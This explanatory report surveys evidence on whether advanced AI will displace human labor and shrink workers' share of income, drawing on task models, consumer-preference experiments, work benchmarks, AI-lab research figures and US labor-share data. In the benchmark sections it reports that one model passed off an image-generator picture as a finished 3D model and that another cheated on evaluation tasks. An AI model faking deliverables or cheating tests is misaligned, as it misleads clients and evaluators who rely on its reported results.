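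The blog's case relies on the assumption that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests will extend to physical work, which is a large leap. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 driverless race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But most of Jones and Tonetti's industry data end in 2017, and none go beyond 2023, so they can't show whether recent AI has changed the pace.

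The faster version of the model partly addresses the complaint about relying on the past, since it lets machines everywhere improve at a rate previously seen only in computers. Coey was responding to the January draft, whose main results came from historical patterns alone. He concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them. Nobody has yet repeated Jones and Tonetti's historical exercise with his changes.

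Even if weak links hold back growth, they don't have to be human. Bayesian Investor expects the important limits after 2030 to be things like energy, and Conversable Economist mentions land, natural resources and slow political change. An economy short of electricity could grow slowly with hardly any workers. Slow growth alone is therefore weak evidence that production still needs people.

A task that stays human is not necessarily a weak link. Jones and Tonetti's list also includes professional sports. Their model treats every task as essential, so taken literally it implies that an economy without professional sports would produce nothing. Sports fit Restrepo's category of supplementary work much better, because even if fans always insist on human athletes, factories and hospitals can expand without more of them.

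## The case that demand for people and new kinds of work preserve human labor

Professional athletes could keep their jobs after AGI because fans want to watch people. Demand of this kind is one reason to expect human labor to keep its value. Some economists also expect new kinds of work to replace the work machines take over, as has happened before. Others expect laws and slow-moving organizations to limit the use of machines. Any of these could keep people employed, but it is less clear that they could keep labor's share of income high.

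### Jobs that outlived their automation

In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the economist Adam Ozimek describes jobs that have survived automation. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, yet bars and hotels still hire pianists, and the United States has over 200,000 musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. Tablets that let diners order and pay at the table arrived in 2013, but the country still has 1.9 million waiters. Ozimek accepts that cheaper machines sometimes replace people. Sound films eliminated the jobs of musicians who accompanied silent films, and factories now make most furniture.

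A job can survive and still employ a smaller share of the population. One reader of Ozimek's essay replied that the US population has grown more than 4.5-fold since 1900 but the number of musicians only 2.5-fold, so there are about half as many musicians per person.

The same problem applies to income. Suppose an economy produces 100 and spends 20 of it on services only people can provide. If AI raises output to 1,000, spending on those services has to reach 200 to stay at 20% of output. If spending only doubles to 40, everyone who provides those services could keep their job at twice the pay, but the share would still fall to 4%.

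What happens depends on the income elasticity of this spending, the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%.

| Income elasticity | Spending on human services when output is 1,000 | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 6% |
| 1 | 200 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 317 | 32% |

### What richer people buy

There is decent evidence that the elasticity is above one today. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), calls care, education, hospitality, the arts and similar work the "relational sector", because the person is part of what the customer pays for. In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, used data on all consumer spending and found that richer households spend a larger share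 of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services.

Such spending can greatly affect pay. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* estimates that changes in household incomes explain 42% of the rise in the relative wages of high-skill US workers between 1980 and 2016, and 210% of the rise for low-skill workers. The second figure exceeds 100% because other forces partly offset the effect of incomes.

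But these data come from a time when restaurants and schools had to employ people, so they don't show whether consumers wanted human workers or just services that only humans could provide. Only a preference for human workers would sustain demand for human labor after AGI.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested with real money whether buyers pay more for a game when they know a person designed it. Participants designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI working alone designed others. Buyers then stated what they would pay to play them. Buyers who didn't know who had designed a game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the participants' games, and buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more. The difference between the two groups was well within chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also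 made no difference.

The buyers played for about a minute and never met the designers, so the result is better evidence against a premium for human-made products than against a premium for concerts or therapy, where the customer spends time with the person. Conlon and Schwardmann are also unsure whether the result extends to markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

Other experiments do find a premium. Imas reports one, run with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to that of AI-generated work, apparently because bidders saw anything made by AI as easy to reproduce. Knowledge at Wharton describes earlier research in which consumers preferred human labor for certain products. There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. According to *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated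 as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026), the art platform Cara, which bans AI-generated work, is early evidence of a separate market for human art, but does not yet show that buyers will keep paying more for it.

Customers sometimes prefer not to deal with a person. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, studied 241,517 choices between a robot and a human courier at Alibaba's delivery stations. Customers were about 11% more likely to choose the robot when the package was one they might want to keep private, and slightly more likely to choose a person in bad weather.

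### Whether compute can outweigh the human touch

Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace human athletes, but Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and argues that it might win over someone who would otherwise prefer a person. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

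How far pay can rise depends on who is right. In the example above, human services keep their 20% share only if spending on them rises tenfold, and so must pay if the same people work the same hours. That pay has no ceiling unless enough compute can win customers over, in which case the cost of the compute sets one.

Restrepo's doctor is a persuasive example because the parents want the child to recover and will take whatever works. A fan who wants to see how fast a person can run 100 meters would not accept a faster machine as a substitute. Much of today's relational work, including nursing and teaching, is probably more like the doctor's work than the sprinter's.

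Societies could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and show that enough of them would keep labor scarce and wages rising even after machines could do everything. But they say these jobs might not stay reserved for people. Leaving cases to human judges would be hard to defend if AI judges became demonstrably fairer, and robot priests might become impossible to tell from human ones, perhaps by making deliberate mistakes.

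Public support for such reservations is narrow. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automating about 30% of the occupations with today's AI and 58% if AI became better and cheaper than people. Search Engine Journal adds that respondents had strong moral objections to automating about 12%, including clergy, childcare workers and athletes, however well AI performed. These percentages weight every occupation equally, regardless of how many people it employs or how much it pays.

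### Whether human services could dominate spending

Philip Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) how even a mild preference for human services could push labor's share of income toward 100%, though he doesn't expect this to happen. The argument relies on the fact that machines can multiply while the supply of human time can't.

Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

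10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services, fixed at 1. Goods matter much more than services, since they can add up to 10 units of satisfaction and services at most 1. But each extra unit of goods adds less than the one before, and prices depend on what the last unit adds. Once goods are plentiful enough, their price falls faster than their quantity rises, and total spending on them shrinks.

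The middle column of the table shows the result. The right-hand column shows the result if inventors instead keep creating new kinds of goods, so that the range of goods, N, grows in step with the quantity of goods. The first term in the formula then becomes 10N × (1 − e^(−K/N)).

| Quantity of goods | Human services' share of spending, no new kinds of goods | Share when new kinds keep appearing |
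|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

Trammell thinks history looks more like the right-hand column. As people grew richer, they invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted instead that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

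His other main argument is that going to a concert takes time people could spend on something else. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, they might turn down a human performance even if it were free. The money people no longer spend on ordinary goods could also go to land, natural resources and other scarce things.

Imas replies that human services include much more than the arts. By his count, the relational sector already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. He also argues that factory goods displaced craftsmen because most households were too poor to pay for anything else, and that this won't be true of a rich society. But he accepts that labor's share of income may fall, and claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy.

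In a comment on the essay, Trammell objects to Imas's use of billionaires' spending as a guide to future demand, because billionaires choose from the goods that exist now and AI will invent others. Hubmer's work supports this objection. As Trammell summarizes it, the US labor share fell in recent decades, even though incomes rose and richer people favored labor-intensive goods, because new technology kept creating more uses for capital.

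The arts figure probably understates how much people value human contact, and the 50 million figure probably overstates it, because patients hire nurses largely for their skill. Even a share well above 1% might not help most workers, since a few famous performers could earn much of it.

### Whether AI would also do the new tasks

New tasks have a better record than human services of preserving human work. Imas cites a figure that six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940. The creation of new tasks is the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, and it helps explain why two centuries of automation haven't left people without work.

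In the past, new kinds of jobs went to people because machines couldn't do them. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what output is wanted, writes a request, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People could do all of these things long before the job existed. An AI with all of these abilities could do the job from the day the job appeared.

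Before AI reaches that point, how well new tasks protect human labor depends on how long AI takes to learn them. If three new tasks appear every year and AI takes 20 years to learn each one, people have 60 of them to do at any time. If AI takes only one year, people have three, and 60 new tasks would have to appear every year to bring the number back to 60.

Directing AI systems is an obvious candidate for new human work, and the game experiment tested a small version of it. Conlon and Schwardmann let human designers play their games and give the coding agent three rounds of instructions. The AI working alone wrote only one set of instructions and never played the game. Buyers still offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for amateur designers' games. The AI also beat professionals from creative industries, by a smaller margin. Both the amateurs and the professionals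 had expected to win. Designing a small game in minutes is a limited test, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that good taste will reliably keep people in charge of AI systems.

In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham hoped that people could stay ahead by using AI to become more capable and take on ever more complex tasks. She came to doubt that this would protect their share of income, because high pay for the remaining human work gives developers a reason to automate it. If AGI means AI that can do every task people can, as it does for Korinek and Suh, new tasks offer no protection unless customers insist on a person or laws require one.

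### Delay and permanent limits

Law, liability and habit can keep people in work after AI has become capable and cheap, but many of these obstacles only delay automation. Developments Today's *A prominent AI skeptic has not changed his core view* describes an example from Daron Acemoglu, the economist behind much of the research on new tasks. An X-ray technician takes images but also handles patient histories, records and day-to-day operations, and AI may need separate software connections and oversight to take over each of these. Setting those up could take a hospital years, but it only has to be done once, and other hospitals can copy it.

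A legal ban can last much longer, though only as long as lawmakers keep it. Korinek and Suh model cases where society automates a task some time after doing so becomes possible, and cases where it never does. If every task is eventually automated, the delay postpones the collapse in wages but doesn't prevent it.

Even a permanent legal requirement may preserve little work. Suppose the law requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis, and AI cuts the time this takes from 20 minutes to two. The same number of diagnoses would then take a tenth as many hours of doctors' time, and patients would have to seek ten times as many to keep those hours from falling.

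A government could also slow automation to raise wages. Korinek and Suh calculate the best constant pace, which is (1 − σ) times the economy's long-run growth rate, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With growth of 5% a year, as in the earlier example, and an elasticity of 0.5, machines should take over 2.5% of the remaining human tasks each year. Wages would then grow by 5% a year. If machines took over 5% each year instead, wages would stop growing.

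In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the policy gives up little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output that full automation would have made possible. A government would have to keep defending the policy as the lost output grew, so a limit meant to be permanent could easily turn into a delay.

### The 2024 dispute over growth

Slow adoption was also central to a debate about AI's effects over the next decade. In a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimated that AI could profitably do only about 5% of tasks within ten years. MIT Sloan reports that he expected this to raise US GDP by a total of about 1% over that period.

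If AI does 5% of the economy's work and makes it 20% cheaper, the total saving is 1%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year, using the same kind of calculation but interpreting the evidence more optimistically. Their median estimate was that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or roughly 7% over a decade. Modest changes to the inputs can produce a gap that large. If AI did 20% of the work and made it 35% cheaper, the saving would be 7%.

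Neither estimate is about AGI. Acemoglu's could be right for its ten years and still be compatible with full automation later.

Acemoglu hasn't softened his view. A February 2026 interview with him, listed by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, is titled *AI Is Not Improving Productivity*. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported the opposite view from Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who said updated US data for 2025 suggested that companies were moving from investing in reorganizing around AI to a "harvest phase" in which that investment pays off. If he is right, the slow start was a delay rather than a limit on AI's productivity gains. The Decoder objects that the growth he cites could come largely from spending on AI infrastructure rather than from the use of AI.

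In March 2026, Imas also concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised national data were starting to show gains from AI. In August, Syverson (2026) accepted that AI had raised productivity in particular businesses but thought it was too early to be certain of any effect on the economy as a whole.

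## How close AI systems are to doing paid work at competitive cost

National productivity data reflect only what firms have already done with AI. To learn what AI could do, researchers give it work that people normally get paid for and compare its output with a professional's. AI's performance depends heavily on the kind of work. The best models match or beat professionals about three quarters of the time on one leading test, but fail five out of six projects on another.

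### Office tasks with complete instructions

OpenAI built the first of these tests, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), to sample digital work across the economy. It covers the digital occupations that earn the most in each of nine large sectors. These 44 occupations pay about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

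When the test came out in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. The top model in later results reached about 74%. Because ties count in AI's favor, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons ended in ties, it would score 55%.

GDPval leaves out physical work, conversations with colleagues, company software and anything that depends on unwritten knowledge, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of these jobs. Each task also comes with everything needed to do it, whereas in most jobs people have to work out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect rising scores on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained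 for a high score to imply that AI can fully automate a profession.

Even on the tasks GDPval covers, much of the human work can remain. Suppose a professional lets AI attempt a seven-hour task, spends an hour checking the result, and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. If AI succeeds with probability p, she works an average of

1 + 7 × (1 − p) hours.

If a worker spends an hour checking a model's attempt at a seven-hour task and redoes the task when the attempt fails, the work takes an average of 4.7 hours at a success rate of 47.6%. At 74%, it takes 2.8 hours, or 40% of the original time. An hour of checking is realistic, since GDPval's graders took more than an hour per comparison.

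AI's progress on text-based work seems gradual. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. AI mostly improved a little on many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. If that continues, a sudden drop in wages like the one in Restrepo's algorithm-bound transition is less likely, at least for office work.

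### Freelance projects from start to finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. An average project took a professional about 25 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. In one project, a client wants a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus photorealistic images of it. AI gets credit only if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's.

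The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% (6 projects) at launch to 15.8% (38 projects). Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the higher score. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives that score as 16.1% and dates it to July 2026. Part of the improvement came from better tools around the models. Each model had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticized its drafts. Employers can use such tools too, so it hardly matters to them whether the improvement came from the models or the tools. Stronger models have come out since July, so AI can probably do more of these projects now.

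AI's work on these projects is also hard to check. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. An automated judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the 6.3% it got from human evaluators. Catching a fake like this requires opening the 3D file in the right software and inspecting it. AI judges do this no more reliably than AI workers, so for now people have to do the checking.

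### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

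Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. METR's method assumes that AI's difficulty with a task rises in line with the logarithm of the time people need for it. With a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, these two figures fit a simple rule:

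odds of success = 16 hours ÷ length of the task.

The odds of success on a four-hour task are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. By the same rule, the horizon is 51 minutes at 95% reliability and about 10 minutes at 99%.

Those last two numbers are not very reliable. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

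METR's original test also has too few long tasks to measure the most capable systems reliably. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the test's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

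*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

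Users describe a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. In the reviews that the blogger thezvi collects in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, users praise it for hard mathematics but complain that it often misjudges what they want.

Time horizons also don't carry over well to other kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate does not fall as projects get longer. AI can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A 16-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do a two-day job for an architect.

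### Research inside AI companies

AI companies have started publishing figures on how much of their own research AI can do. These figures are valuable because the research is paid work, but the companies choose what to measure, and outsiders can check very little of what they report.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

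OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents finish tasks on their own. The table's first two rows show its figures. The other two rows extend those figures with the kind of curve METR uses, treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks.

| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
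| Implied horizon at 50% | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The task length at which AI succeeds 50% of the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time barely changed. In October, doubling the length of a task reduced the success rate only from 46% to 35%, so most failures must have had causes other than length. If AI fails because it misunderstands the request or makes a poor judgment, it will fail on some short tasks too.

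Two data points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But these figures are close to Naam's estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By his calculation, extrapolations from METR's test give task lengths 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the field well might be up to ten times faster.

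OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to AI agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The agents' success rates overstate AI's progress if researchers learned which tasks suit it, but understate it if they started delegating harder ones.

Success also varies by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 58% for analysis and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. New ideas still come mostly from people. The researchers responsible for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent with key insights, and another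 said his idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this lead in ideas for long.

### Faster work and faster progress

A researcher who finishes tasks faster doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR examined internal data and interviewed employees.

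Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. But it also reports that the company's index of model capabilities was rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of this acceleration to AI, which mostly assists researchers and seldom works fully on its own.

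METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the two numbers would be compatible, because the weak-link argument also applies within a single company. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only 1.8 times faster.

The 1.9 could be too high, because Anthropic's index covers tasks with easily checked answers, where AI improves fastest, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. It could also be too low, since automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

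Researchers also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it, whereas Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarizes, attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Readers can't easily decide between them because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

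OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between activity and results. By October, each researcher was running 11 times as much agent work per day as in May. Yet the company's index of model capabilities has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for leading models since late 2024. This comparison is loose, because the two indexes use different tests and October's research may not improve models until months later, but it suggests that the number of agents is a poor measure of their contribution.

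### What a finished task costs

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long, but employers care about the cost of a finished task:

cost per finished task = (price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate.

If the price per token halves but a new model uses three times as many tokens, each attempt costs 50% more. Models can differ nearly this much in the number of steps they take per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took an average of 24 steps per GDPval task, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 took 60.

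Artificial Analysis puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra at $7.09 per task on a set of coding tests. If half of the attempts at such tasks succeeded and checking each attempt took $40 of an engineer's time, a finished task would cost about $94, including $80 for checking. Free AI would reduce the total only to $80. For work like this, AI that needs less checking would save far more than cheaper AI.

The price of a given level of performance seems to be falling quickly. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own charts show its GPT-6.2 models matching Anthropic's best scores at a far lower price. But customers who always want the best results may not save as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive puzzles, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% for $1,500, while the larger GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% for $4,100, nearly three times as much. The cost of using the same model can also vary with the software setup. In a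 different setup, Astra scored only 70.3% and cost $24,200.

The Remote Labor Index allows a rough comparison between the cost of using AI and what freelancers charge. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the total value of the index's 240 projects as $144,000, an average of $600 each. If a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, a 15.8% success rate reduces freelancer fees by an average of 0.158 × $600, or about $95, per project. The client saves money only if running the AI and checking its work cost less than that.

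The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. Average spending was probably lower, because the center chose limits that most projects wouldn't reach, but the cost of checking a 25-hour project could easily use up the rest of the $95. So for this mix of work, trying AI is at best close to breaking even.

A client who knew in advance which projects AI could do would do much better, paying at most $150, plus the cost of checking, for work worth $600. AI can therefore reach cost parity on some kinds of project long before it does on average. General-purpose models have also made the computer-vision estimate that Thompson and colleagues cite largely outdated.

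In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents per day at the prices the company charges customers, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, the respondents depend on these tools every day, and OpenAI is still paying for both the agents and the researchers. Still, this suggests that AI is already competing with people for the same budget in at least one well-paid occupation.

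### Physical work

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes physical work, and there is much less evidence about it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark where the previous best score was 20%. The blogger thezvi takes this as a sign that general-purpose AI will soon master robotics.

Doubling a score in one step is impressive and gives some support to Korinek and Suh's view that the difficulty of physical work is largely computational. But a benchmark can't show how many hours a robot works in a warehouse or hospital before it needs a person's help, how often it breaks, or what each hour costs. Until robots' owners publish such figures, there is little basis for saying how close machines are to matching the cost of human labor in physical work.

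### When AI might cross the thresholds

Most forecasts based on this evidence are about software and AI research, not the whole economy, and they use different thresholds:

| Forecast | What AI would be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025 | A large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks | Within a decade |
| AI 2027, fast scenario, 2025 | Software tasks that take people more than a year | End of 2027 |
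| OpenAI's target, September 2026 | Research on AI under human supervision | March 2028 |

AI 2027 is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As Naam describes it, the original version had AI completing months-long tasks by late 2026. The group has since revised its forecasts.

In recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up the development of better AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings at Anthropic puts the full version less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

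Naam's criticism should delay such dates by an amount that depends on which trend continues. If AI handles real tasks only a thirty-third as long as the benchmark suggests, it needs about five doublings to reach today's benchmark figure. That would take 20 months at one doubling every four months, the rate often quoted for METR's test. The 80% horizons implied by OpenAI's data doubled only about every 19 months, and at that rate it would take about eight years.

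## What wage, employment and income data show so far

If AI were already replacing a large part of human work, workers' share of income should be falling and employers should need fewer hours of labor. In the United States, that share has reached a record low, but most of the decline happened before modern AI existed, and hours worked are still rising slightly.

### The record low in the labor share

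Workers received 52.8% of the value of US nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cited the figure in a November speech at Yale and put the share at 60–65% in the decades after the Second World War. The share began to fall in 2001, fell faster after the pandemic, and dropped especially steeply over the past year.

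| Period | US labor share, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1960 (highest) | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Most quarters since 2010 | 54–57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026, as published in September | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026, preliminary | 53.0% |

*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives the 1960 peak and the range since 2010, and *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the figure for 2000. U.S. workers' share of national income has fallen by about 11 percentage points since 2000. If it was between 54% and 57% when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, 7 to 10 points of that decline came before the release.

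The labor share has also fallen in other countries. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found a downward trend in 42 of the 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. They attributed about half of the decline to cheaper machinery and equipment. That explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one, but most of the estimates described earlier are below one.

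### Why published figures differ

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) also describes the third-quarter figure of 53.0% as the lowest on record, although it is higher than the second-quarter figure of 52.8%. Both descriptions can be correct only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since raised its second-quarter figure above 53.0%. Barr was still using 52.8% a week after the new data came out.

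The Bureau often revises its estimates. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported a first estimate of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, which the Bureau later lowered to 53.7%. The Bureau had called 54.1% a record low, so it must have already raised the 53.8% record low that Reuters reported in February.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimates before it has complete data on output, pay and hours. In March 2026, it lowered its estimates of hours worked in six consecutive quarters, which raised measured productivity even though output hadn't changed. The labor share is routinely revised by a few tenths of a point, so a single quarter's change is weak evidence. Revisions of that size are far too small to cast doubt on an 11-point decline.

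By a separate Commerce Department measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, that share peaked at about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is likely to be the first year since 1929 in which it falls below half. This measure covers the whole economy, including the rental value of owner-occupied homes, which takes hardly any labor to generate. It leaves out the work of the self-employed, for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds an estimate. The two percentages therefore can't be compared directly, but both are at record lows.

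### Pay, prices and the latest drop

The steep drop over the past year might look like the first sign of AI replacing workers. To check this, the change in the labor share can be split into three parts:

change in labor share ≈ growth of hourly pay − growth of output per hour − growth of output prices.

The table applies this to the Bureau's September data for the business sector, which is almost the same as the nonfarm business sector. All figures are annual rates.

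| | Early 2024 to mid-2025 | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | +4.4% | +3.5% |
| Output per hour | +2.4% | +2.1% |
| Output prices | +1.9% | +4.7% |
| Labor share | About 0 | −3.3% |

The 3.3% fall lowered the labor share by about 1.8 percentage points. Productivity grew no faster that year than in the period before, when the labor share was flat, but prices rose much faster and pay growth slowed.

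Output per hour has not accelerated, as it should have if firms were suddenly replacing workers with AI on a large scale. Oil probably explains part of the rise in prices, and expensive oil brings producers more income without requiring many more workers. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, points to oil-driven inflation in the spring and summer of 2026. AI may also have contributed by raising the prices of scarce chips and computing, but that would be an effect of building AI, not of replacing workers with it.

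Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports that hourly compensation in the third quarter was 4.5% higher than a year earlier, or 1.0% higher after consumer price inflation. In the September release, real hourly compensation had been 0.1% lower than a year earlier. According to RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges More Than Expected In Q3* (2026), the Bureau now estimates that second-quarter productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.1% and unit labor costs at 1.9%. Together these imply pay growth of about 4.0%, compared with the 2.6% published in September.

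### Competing explanations for the long decline

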